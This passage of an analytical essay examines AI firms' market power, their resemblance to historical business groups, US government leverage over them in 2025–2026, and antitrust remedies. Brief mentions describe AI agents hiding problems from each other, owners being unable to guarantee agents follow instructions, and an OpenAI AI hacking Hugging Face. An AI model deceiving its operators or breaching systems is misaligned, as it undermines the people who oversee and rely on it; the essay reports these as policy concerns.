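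These stakes resemble the cross-shareholdings of the Japanese keiretsu, but most of them run in only one direction. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, for example, but not the reverse. OpenAI does have the right to acquire up to about 10% of the chipmaker AMD if the two companies meet certain targets. The main purpose of cross-shareholding in Japan was to protect managers from a takeover, which these stakes do not do.

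A contract can give an investor more influence than its shares do. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier and was also building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. In its funding round that October, OpenAI made investors agree not to back its rivals. An investor can also get most of the benefits of an acquisition without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

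In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) play down these connections. They point out that no large technology company controls OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI have quarrelled as often as they have worked together. OpenAI has since bought computing from several of Microsoft's competitors. Counting all these companies as one group would therefore overstate how far they act together, but the companies would probably all suffer if demand for AI fell sharply.

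### Who benefits from economies of scope

According to Korinek and Vipra, training an AI model has a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use has a smaller one, and running it is cheap. Since one model can write code, plan a holiday and give health advice, they expect very large economies of scope.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and adapting it to an industry costs $20 million. A firm that uses the model in ten industries spends $1.2 billion, or $120 million per industry. A specialist that trained its own model for one industry would spend $1.02 billion, so it could not compete at these costs.

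But the specialist can rent a model instead of training one. Suppose an AI firm spends $1 million a year running its model for one legal business. If competition between AI firms keeps the price at $1.1 million, a law firm that rents the model has almost the same costs as a legal business that the AI firm owns. If only one AI firm sells a suitable model and can charge $3 million, the law firm is at a serious disadvantage. Even then, the AI firm might prefer to stay out of law and collect $2 million above its costs from each such customer.

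The advantage of owning the model depends on how much AI firms compete with each other and on who gets the newest model first. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Morgan Stanley, access to GPT-4 before its public release, and Korinek and Vipra worry that such privileges could distort competition among customers. An AI firm with its own bank or drug company could give that business the best model months before anyone else, or never sell the model to others.

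### Is AI a natural monopoly?

In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Railways are the classic example, because a second track between the same towns mostly duplicates the first. Legal scholars including Tejas Narechania have argued that AI models have the same cost structure.

By late 2024, 16 AI developers had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of its rivals a year earlier. Korinek and Vipra did not find a monopoly then, but they were concerned that competition might not last. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year. If the market leaves $10 billion a year to pay for training and a leading model costs $2 billion, five firms can cover their costs. If the cost triples to $6 billion and the market doesn't grow, only one can. The market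 has grown enormously, though, and nobody knows whether it or the cost of training will grow faster.

They also describe a feedback loop in which an AI firm uses its best model to help build the next one. The firm with the best model may therefore improve fastest, which would let it pull further ahead unless each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with railways fails because copying last year's best model is cheap. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a better model about a year and a half later for just over $5 million, and let anyone download it. (That figure leaves out the research that came before the final training run, but GPT-4's probably does too.) They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs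 $1 billion to train today would cost

$1 billion ÷ 2³ = $125 million

in two years. Prices have fallen too. In spring 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for every million tokens, or word fragments, that its o3 model read. In August it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, which was more capable.

They also doubt that popular models will improve faster because they collect more data from users. AI firms now improve their models largely by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which depends more on well-designed problems than on users. Their argument is less convincing for work such as drug development, where only an experiment can check the answer and, as the XtalPi employee said, other companies have the data.

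The case for competition also depends on whether last year's model is good enough. It usually is for summarising documents, but in a contest the side with the weaker model may lose. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, a 2026 article on his site Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith gives the example of cybersecurity, where a bank can't defend itself with a cheaper model if attackers have the best one. He expects the same in lawsuits and high-speed trading. Smith had thought AI might become a low-margin business like airlines, but he changed his mind as Anthropic and OpenAI pulled ahead in tools that write software.

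Google's models have since also been among the strongest, so a two-firm market has not emerged. The evidence so far fits Goldstein and Salib better for ordinary uses of AI, where open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leaders can charge. But customers who need the very best model have only about three firms to choose from.

### Can AI run a conglomerate?

Harold Geneen could supervise ITT's many businesses only as far as his time and attention allowed. Hoffman suggests that Geneen lacked the right tools, and that AI could become the "glue" that lets one head office manage almost any number of companies.

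Part of this claim is plausible. If Claude helps people check documents in about an eighth of the time, as it did at Enveda, a head office can examine many more businesses. Mithril is an even better example, because Tranbarger used Claude to manage contracts, schedules and experiments at 11 outside laboratories and went from an idea to results in mice in under 18 months.

But Mithril did this as an independent company, with money from a venture-capital firm, some part-time scientific advisers and a model that others could also rent. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm does a task itself when organising it internally costs less than buying it. AI can lower both costs. Suppose a task costs $10 million to organise internally and $12 million to buy. If AI cuts those costs to $5 million and $4 million, the company should buy the task instead of doing it itself. Better management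 tools could therefore make firms smaller. At least until Anthropic bought it, Mithril was as much evidence that AI could make firms smaller as that it could make them larger.

Besides time to read reports, a head office also needs accurate reports and good judgment about where to invest. ITT's division chiefs knew what Geneen wanted to see, and the company's accounts made its growth look better than it was. An AI system that reads every report will find some misleading figures, but managers will have AI systems to help them write the reports. Someone still has to decide whether to put the next billion dollars into rockets or chatbots, and there is little evidence yet that a model makes such decisions better than investors do.

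Hoffman raises two objections to her own argument. Investors can use the same models to see which parts of a conglomerate are doing badly, which would make it easier to demand a breakup. And if AI makes good management cheap for everyone, a company will stand out by its knowledge of its own industry, which favours specialists. Honeywell, one of the older American conglomerates, was splitting into three companies while Musk and Bezos were assembling new groups.

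### A company staffed by copies

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai 2019) makes a more radical argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. It starts with why companies stop growing. In many industries a larger company has lower costs, and a merger can also remove a markup. For example, if a mine produces coal for $50 a tonne and sells it for $80, a steelmaker will use less coal than it would if it owned the mine and paid only the $50.

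The costs of getting people to work together reduce these gains, and they rise faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to coordinate, while a thousand form 499,500. In a hierarchy, most of these pairs don't need to talk, but managers compete for promotion, hide bad news and need other managers to watch them. At some size these costs outweigh the gains, and the company stops growing.

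Dai argues that most of these costs arise because people want different things. If all of a company's workers were copies of one AGI that served the owner, they would have no reason to deceive each other or compete for promotion. The company could then grow much larger than any that exists now. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of a single AGI should not run the entire economy.

The 2026 versions of this idea are more modest. Hoffman's holding company still has human managers and needs only an owner with better AI, data and strategy than other people. Smith worries that a few "Robot Lords" will own the AI that does most of the work, but his argument depends on high profits, not on the size of any one company.

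Dai's argument faces several objections. Copies of a model need chips to run, and Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, by one estimate. Much of the economy also depends on things that nobody can copy, such as oil fields, harbours and patients willing to join a trial. A drug company with a million extra AI researchers would still have to wait to see whether its patients recovered. These limits slow growth but don't favour small companies, because large companies can also buy assets such as oil fields.

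Domain knowledge is a weaker obstacle in the long run. A model used in an industry for several years can learn much of what its specialists know, if it has the data. For now, that data is hard to get, as Anthropic has found with banks and drugmakers.

A more serious problem for the argument is that rivals can have copies too. If every steelmaker can rent the same agents, they all save the same coordination costs and none gains an advantage over the others. Companies might become larger on average without any of them dominating. Dai's conclusion also requires that gains from size continue indefinitely, or that one firm keeps the best model to itself.

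Copies may also coordinate less well than Dai assumes. An agent told to maximise the steel division's results may hide a problem from the agent that runs the mine, even if both are the same model, because their instructions give them different aims. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a group has 20 companies, and each company's finance chief has a 10% chance of missing a certain kind of fraud. If the chiefs are 20 different people who judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is practically zero. If they are copies of one model that see the same evidence and respond identically, the chance is 10%, and it stays at 10% however many more copies check the work.

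Dai also assumes that the copies do what their owner wants, which AI firms can't yet guarantee even for a single agent. The argument is therefore best read as describing what could happen if that problem were solved and one firm had a lasting lead. No company has yet grown large in the way Dai describes.

### How large the AI firms are

Comparisons of AI firms with older business groups often mix up revenue, assets and market value. By revenue, the AI firms are still small next to the economy. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of just $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. American output is roughly $32 trillion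 a year, so the ratio is

$100 billion ÷ $32,000 billion ≈ 0.3%.

ITT's sales equalled about 0.6% of American output in 1971, and the Morgan group's revenues equalled about 6.5% in the early 1930s. The AI firms' revenue is less than 0.1% of world output, which is about $110 trillion.

Even these percentages overstate the firms' contribution to national output, which counts only the value each company adds. If an AI firm has $50 billion of revenue and pays $30 billion to cloud companies, it adds $20 billion. The same problem affects the figures for ITT and Morgan, so comparing the percentages is fairer than relying on any one of them.

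The growth of the two firms' revenue matters more than its current level. If their combined revenue doubled every year while American output stayed the same, it would rise from 0.3% of that output to 5% in four years and pass the Morgan group's share in the fifth. Their revenue has recently grown faster than that, but few companies keep doubling once they are this large.

Market value gives a much bigger number. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. That equals about 5.5% of a year's American output, but the comparison means little because market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future. If Anthropic's share price halved in a day, the company would still have the same customers and models.

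Asset figures can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating an AI firm's economic reach. The American groups of the 1930s held a large share of corporate assets because they owned railways and power stations, but an AI firm that rents its computers can serve a large part of an economy while owning very little of it.

Goldstein and Salib show how far these measures could diverge. In a scenario they consider plausible, the world economy grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion, and together they account for

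$40 trillion ÷ $672 trillion ≈ 6%

of the total. Competition is so fierce that each keeps only 1% of its revenue, or $100 billion, as profit. None of the four has the power to raise prices, so a competition authority would find nothing wrong. Yet four companies would be doing about 6% of the world's work, close to the share of American output that the Morgan group's revenues equalled when Congress decided that such groups were too powerful. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe the companies in this scenario as "immensely powerful".

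## AI firms and governments depend on each other, 2025 and 2026

The largest AI firms' revenue is small relative to the economy, but the US government already treats their best models as a matter of national security. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. But the government relies on the firms' systems for military work, and in September it largely left the firms to police themselves.

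### What Washington can grant or withhold

Data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and the Department of Energy offered sites at four of its facilities. In September 2026 Trump again backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). But states regulate most electricity companies and local councils decide most planning questions, so the federal government controls only part of what a data centre needs.

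The US government has more control over exports. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, which would not reduce any security risk the chips posed.

Federal contracts add fairly little to the firms' income. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a firm with $50 billion of annual revenue received the full amount in one year, it would make up only 0.4% of that revenue. But the government can do more to a firm than cancel its contract. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic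 a "supply chain risk", which could also make military contractors drop it. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work almost immediately. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked much of the campaign against Anthropic, but the administration kept defending the label in court.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to a comment reproduced in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. One clause of the order ruled out any mandatory licence. As Just Security pointed out, Trump could not lawfully have created one without existing authority from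 Congress.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company switched off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, said officials had described only one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could do the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order apparently followed a warning from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

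The Commerce Department relied on export rules, under which giving certain technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. A Harvard Law Review essay calls these rules a "strained fit" for the purpose. An earlier rule would have created a category for AI models, but Trump's officials had rescinded it in May 2025.

On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, says that OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model until the White House asked. OpenAI complied, but it said such a process should not become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the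 Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on June 30 after a review. Anthropic restored the models the next day. On July 8 the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licence in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. The description seems fair, because although OpenAI received a request rather than an order, it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Whether the government was wrong to act is a separate question, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos too.

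A short ban can be expensive. Suppose a firm earns $50 billion a year and 40% of it comes from the models that the government blocks. If customers pay nothing during the 19 days and don't switch to the firm's older models, the loss is

$50 billion × 0.40 × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ $1.04 billion.

Presidents in Korea and Russia punished disloyal owners by destroying Kukje and Yukos, a threat that is hard to repeat. The US government can stop a single product for a few weeks and then relent, which would hurt a firm without destroying it. Firms therefore have more reason to believe the government would do it again.

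A modest penalty can make firms behave better only if they know what it is for. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it in September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that stands between a firm and its revenue could demand concessions, including on models' outputs. There is no public evidence that officials have done this, but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

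### The September accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to board committees that would review their progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump, who opposes new federal legislation on AI, praised the firms' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

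A task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On December 3, its leaders and the companies agreed on the first deadlines (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Each company must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by December 31, but faces no penalty if it is late (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, is the fullest account). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards.

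Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would gain from official accreditation, but the problem is real. Like AI auditors, accounting firms take their fees from the companies they audit, but they apply published accounting rules and a federal board inspects their work. AI auditors so far have no equivalent rules or inspections.

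When Samuel Insull asked for regulation in 1898, he accepted commissions with the legal power to set his prices. The six AI companies accepted much less in their accord, though some had asked for more. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law letting the government block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI backed a bill requiring outside audits of the leading developers. The accord's weakness is poor evidence that these two firms captured the government, though it may have suited other signers better.

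### Money, people and expertise

People and companies in the AI industry spent heavily on opposing sides of the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), wants a single set of light national rules instead of many state laws, and said it raised $125 million in 2025. Federal Election Commission filings show that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million that year. They gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. These sums cover only the early part of the campaign.

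The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. resembles the donations that Korean groups made to their presidents, but it evidently did not exempt OpenAI from the limits on GPT-5.6 nine months later. One case can't show whether the gift shortened those limits or had no effect.

Disclosures to Congress show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with about $26 million at Meta. Anthropic had spent $720,000 the year before. The industry does not always get the policies it lobbies for. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws that several large technology companies had wanted.

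People also move between the firms and the government. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that funds Leading the Future, to advise the White House on AI. Tarun Chhabra went from President Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic. In June 2025 the Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time officers to advise it. A government that wants to understand AI has to recruit people who have worked on it, so such moves alone are not a sign of capture. They matter more when an official helps make a decision that affects a former or future employer.

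The alternative is to regulate without enough experts. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said Trump's officials had not hired the people they needed and were running an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan may be partisan, but Trump's own remark about the difficulty of examining models also suggests a shortage of experts. The government has some capacity, since its testers spent weeks examining Fable's safeguards before the launch.

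Officials have also come to rely on the models themselves. When Trump banned Claude from federal agencies in February, he gave the Defense Department six months to replace it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the ban. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. A low introductory price is an ordinary way to win customers, but a model becomes harder to give up as an agency builds more of its work around it.

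### How researchers have studied capture

Most research on the capture of AI policy relies on interviews or on records of access. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy and sorted the kinds of influence they described. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academics, and nine mentioned its control of information. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules with the wrong priorities.

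These counts show which kinds of influence experts recognise, but not how often each kind occurs or whether it changes a law. An expert who has watched lobbyists may also overestimate how much they achieve. As with the survey of firms in former communist countries, the answers would be more convincing alongside evidence from the laws themselves.

In 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials had held that year. Industry attended 84 of them, civil-society groups 12 and academics one. Meetings are easier to verify than opinions, but they measure only access, and officials drafting technical rules have good reasons to talk to the companies that must follow them.

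For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla searched the public records of computer scientists at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Governments turn to academics for independent advice, but the study did not test whether the money changed anyone's advice.

None of these studies traced a proposed rule from a company's request to the final text and compared it with what officials would otherwise have written. That would be the best way to identify capture in Kaufmann's sense, where firms shape the rules. This is especially hard in the United States now because the most important rules are unpublished.

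### A safety pact or a cartel

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that AI firms should slow down because development at the current pace could end in catastrophe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him. Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation through a standards body or antitrust waivers (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

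Suppose two firms both think they should spend three more months testing their next models. If one waits alone, it loses $5 billion of business to the other, but if both wait, neither loses any. Each would prefer that both wait, but neither wants to wait alone, so both release early. An agreement to wait would solve this problem. The pressure to hurry is real. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster testing months before the company's AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

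The same agreement would suit a cartel, because both firms could spend less on the race while customers waited three months longer for a better product. American antitrust law generally treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, and good intentions are not a defence. An engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. So Amodei had a sound reason to ask for protection from antitrust law before making an agreement.

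OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the leading firms had been working together on safety for several weeks and that he did not expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines share safety information. He and Amodei were probably thinking of different kinds of cooperation. An airline can warn its rivals about a faulty engine, but it can't agree with them to fly fewer planes. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill in July to exempt some cooperation on security risks.

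Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the firms' request "a cartel by another name". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In effect, he accused them of trying to keep out competitors by asking for rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing the approval process for cheaper generic versions of its drugs. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but also proposes a way to hold safety talks.

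Industries have misused safety standards in this way. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a national fire-safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic. Plastic lost, 394 to 390. Compliance costs can also hold back smaller competitors, even if nobody intends it. If tests cost $20 million, a firm with $50 billion of revenue spends 0.04% of it on them, while a firm with $100 million spends 20%. This objection applies less to the audit bill that OpenAI supports, because the bill covers only the leading developers.

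On September 21 a consumer lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of having already made an illegal agreement to slow down. The suit claims this could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will need to show that the firms made an agreement, because public calls by several executives for everyone to slow down are not enough.

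Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, thinks technology executives are too competitive to form such a cartel, and writes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants no part of one. Zuckerberg's refusal makes a successful cartel less likely, because Meta could win customers from any firms that held back. It weakens a voluntary safety pact for the same reason. Both a cartel and sincere supporters of a slowdown would therefore want rules that bind every firm.

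The firms' motives can't settle the argument, because they could both believe in the danger and profit from the remedy. There is a strong case for letting the firms share test results and warnings, which existing law may already allow. The case for letting them agree on how fast to develop AI is much weaker, even if the danger is as serious as Amodei believes, because nobody outside the firms could tell whether a delay was necessary or just profitable. The September accord included neither a slowdown nor an exemption.

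### Which pattern fits so far

Regulatory dependence fits the evidence best. The government removed two leading models from the market in one evening, and another firm gave up its planned launch because officials asked it to. Neither firm could rely on published rules. Anthropic could go to court, which Kukje's owner in effect could not, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the three weeks the ban lasted.

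There is some evidence of what Kang called mutual hostages, where neither side can act freely because the other could hurt it too badly. The clearest sign is that the Defense Department needed six months to replace Claude. The quick end to the June ban is weaker evidence, since officials may have lifted it simply because their review satisfied them. But the AI firms are easier to replace than Hyundai was. When Anthropic refused the military's terms, OpenAI was ready to sign. As long as several firms have models of similar quality, the government can punish one and turn to another.

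The evidence for capture is weaker. The firms helped set their own deadlines under an accord without penalties, and investors in AI hold public office. But the firms have not obtained the antitrust exemption, they disagree about which laws they want, and Trump opposed regulation for reasons of his own. Nobody has shown that an AI firm controls appointments as the Guptas did. Divisions in the government could give the firms more power. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi 2026) describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", and in Korea the business groups became the stronger side once power was divided among more people.

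A law that exempted the six signers from rules their smaller rivals had to follow would be strong evidence of capture, as would an antitrust waiver that let the firms set the pace of development without supervision. The firms and the government would be better described as mutual hostages if officials found a serious danger in a model but left it running because hospitals, banks or the military could not work without it. The firms' debts could tie the government to them in a similar way. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centres, then withdrew the idea, and a White House adviser ruled out a bailout. If the government later rescued the firms anyway, that would suggest it considered their failure too dangerous to allow.

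Political favouritism would be easier to detect if the government published how long each model waited for clearance, because researchers could compare the delays with donations and safety test results. Share prices may also help, as they did in Fisman's study of Suharto's Indonesia. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, researchers have been able to see how its share price changes when an official who favours or dislikes the company gains or loses power.

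## Which measures against business groups would work on AI firms

An AI firm could comply with most of the historical measures against business groups and stay about as powerful as before. Suppose a firm called Alder is worth $1 trillion and has revenue of $50 billion a year. Its model unit trains a leading AI model and earns $40 billion by renting it to other businesses. Its services arm earns $9 billion by using the same model to do legal and accounting work. Alder also owns 80% of a listed drug company with $1 billion in revenue. The founders hold 30% of Alder's shares. A cloud company holds 15% and a chip company holds 5%, and Alder is a large customer of both.

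### Tiers, dividends and boards

Israel's law allows a pyramid to have at most two levels of listed companies. Alder and its drug company make up two levels, so they already comply. The drug company could not list a subsidiary, but private investors could still fund one that had no publicly traded shares or bonds. Alder could also list fifty companies on the second level, each in a different industry, because the law limits only the number of levels. The model unit has no outside shareholders of its own, so the limit would not affect it.

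The American dividend tax of the 1940s would cost Alder very little. If the drug company paid out $100 million, Alder would receive $80 million and owe about $11 million in tax at a rate of 14%. Alder could avoid the tax by buying out the drug company's other shareholders. It could also charge the drug company $100 million for using the model, which would leave no profit to pay out to Alder or the outside shareholders. The tax hurt the old groups because their owners relied on dividends passed up through a chain of companies. AI firms mostly reinvest what they earn, and Alder's cloud investor gets much of its return by selling Alder computing.

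Governance reform like Korea's would change more, though perhaps not in the way reformers want. If shareholders elected a seven-member board by cumulative voting, the cloud company's 15% would guarantee it a seat, so a supplier that may also be a competitor would help run Alder. Independent directors might stop Alder from overcharging its drug company. But they would have no duty to a law firm that rents Alder's model and competes with Alder's services arm. If overcharging the law firm raised profits, even a well-run board might approve it.

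### Selling businesses and reviewing new ones

Suppose a court orders Alder to sell the services arm and the drug company. Alder would lose a fifth of its revenue but keep the model. Both businesses would still need the model and would become Alder's customers. Alder could offer them early access to each new model in return for 60% of their profits, which would give it most of the benefits of owning them. The Mitsui family lost its mines when they were sold, but Alder would keep its former subsidiaries' most important asset.

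A structural separation between models and other industries would have the same effect unless it also covered such contracts, though it would at least stop Alder from buying back into those industries. The separation is easy to define for drug companies, which need laboratories and run clinical trials, but much harder for legal services, because a model that can draft a contract will do so for anyone who asks. A rule against owning any application would force Alder to give up its own chatbot, and regulators would have to decide where the model ends and the chatbot begins.

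Israel's policy of reviewing a whole group before granting it a licence looks more promising. If Alder applied to run a power station, officials could consider everything else it controlled and refuse without proving that it had broken a law. But Alder can earn money from an industry without holding a licence there, for example by supplying the model that runs 60% of a country's hospitals without owning any of them.

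In a review designed for AI, officials would therefore have to ask licence holders which models they depend on. Officials could then require a hospital to keep a second supplier ready, which would reduce Alder's power without changing its ownership. The hospital would have to pay for the second supplier, and both suppliers might use the same cloud company. Officials would also have a lot of discretion, and if they kept their methods secret, as Israel's committee did at first, an AI firm would have good reason to fear political favouritism.

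### Dividing the model

A court that split Alder's model unit in two could give each successor a complete copy of the model, whereas a court that splits a railway has to decide which company gets each stretch of track. IG Farben's breakup produced real competitors only because the company already had duplicate laboratories and factories, but a court could duplicate a model as part of the breakup.

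However, the copies would make the successors equal only at the start. Alder's chips and researchers can't be copied, and each successor would get about half of them. If the next model needs $6 billion of computing and each can afford $3 billion, each will have to train a smaller model or take longer. Rivals that the court didn't split up would probably overtake them.

Copying also spreads whatever is dangerous about the model. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of losing its model to thieves. With two firms holding copies, and independent risks, the chance that at least one loses it is

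1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%,

and with five firms it is about 23%. The successors could share one secure data centre, but they would then depend on each other for the asset that the court had tried to divide.

The most serious objection to a breakup is that it could speed up a race between AI firms. If Alder is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend three extra months testing a model and still release first. If Alder is split into two firms with the same model, neither has a lead over the other, so each risks losing customers if it alone delays a release for more testing. Chemical firms patented more after IG Farben's breakup, which was a clear benefit, but people who worry about AI safety might see a similar speedup in AI as the main harm.

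Supporters of a breakup can reply that several firms already have models of similar quality, so one more competitor would add little pressure. A firm with a long lead might also try to extend it instead of spending more time on testing. A testing rule that bound every firm would slow them all, however many there were. The objection is therefore weak where firms are close together. It is much stronger against breaking up a firm that is far ahead, although that firm's power would be the most worrying.

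It is also unclear whether the model market is concentrated enough to justify a breakup. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite an estimate of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025. Anthropic received 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. The usual concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, is then at least

40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834.

American agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its concentration index is above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how much people use each company's models and gets an index of only about 1,150. The index based on spending is higher, but both figures could be right, since cheap and free models may account for a lot of use and very little spending. Splitting the largest firm in half would lower the spending index to 2,034, which is still above the threshold.

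Akimitsu finds far more concentration among the suppliers of AI hardware. The index is 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000, the maximum, for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because only one company makes those machines. American antitrust law can't easily reach these suppliers, because many are abroad or controlled by other governments. Akimitsu instead recommends industrial policy, meaning public support for building new capacity. This concentration is a good reason to pay attention to chips, but a country can depend too heavily on both a foreign chip supplier and a domestic AI firm.

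### Slow laws and national champions

The United States took more than fifteen years to break up its utility groups under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Israel gave its business groups six years to reduce their pyramids to two levels of companies. If a government had started a reform on Israel's timetable when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the final deadline would be in late 2028. *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argues that antitrust enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets, and the Google and Meta cases support that argument.

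Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, prefer rules that apply before any harm occurs. They divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The products change quickly, but in their view the layers and the companies that dominate them are stable enough to regulate. They add that waiting would give AI companies time to entrench their power.

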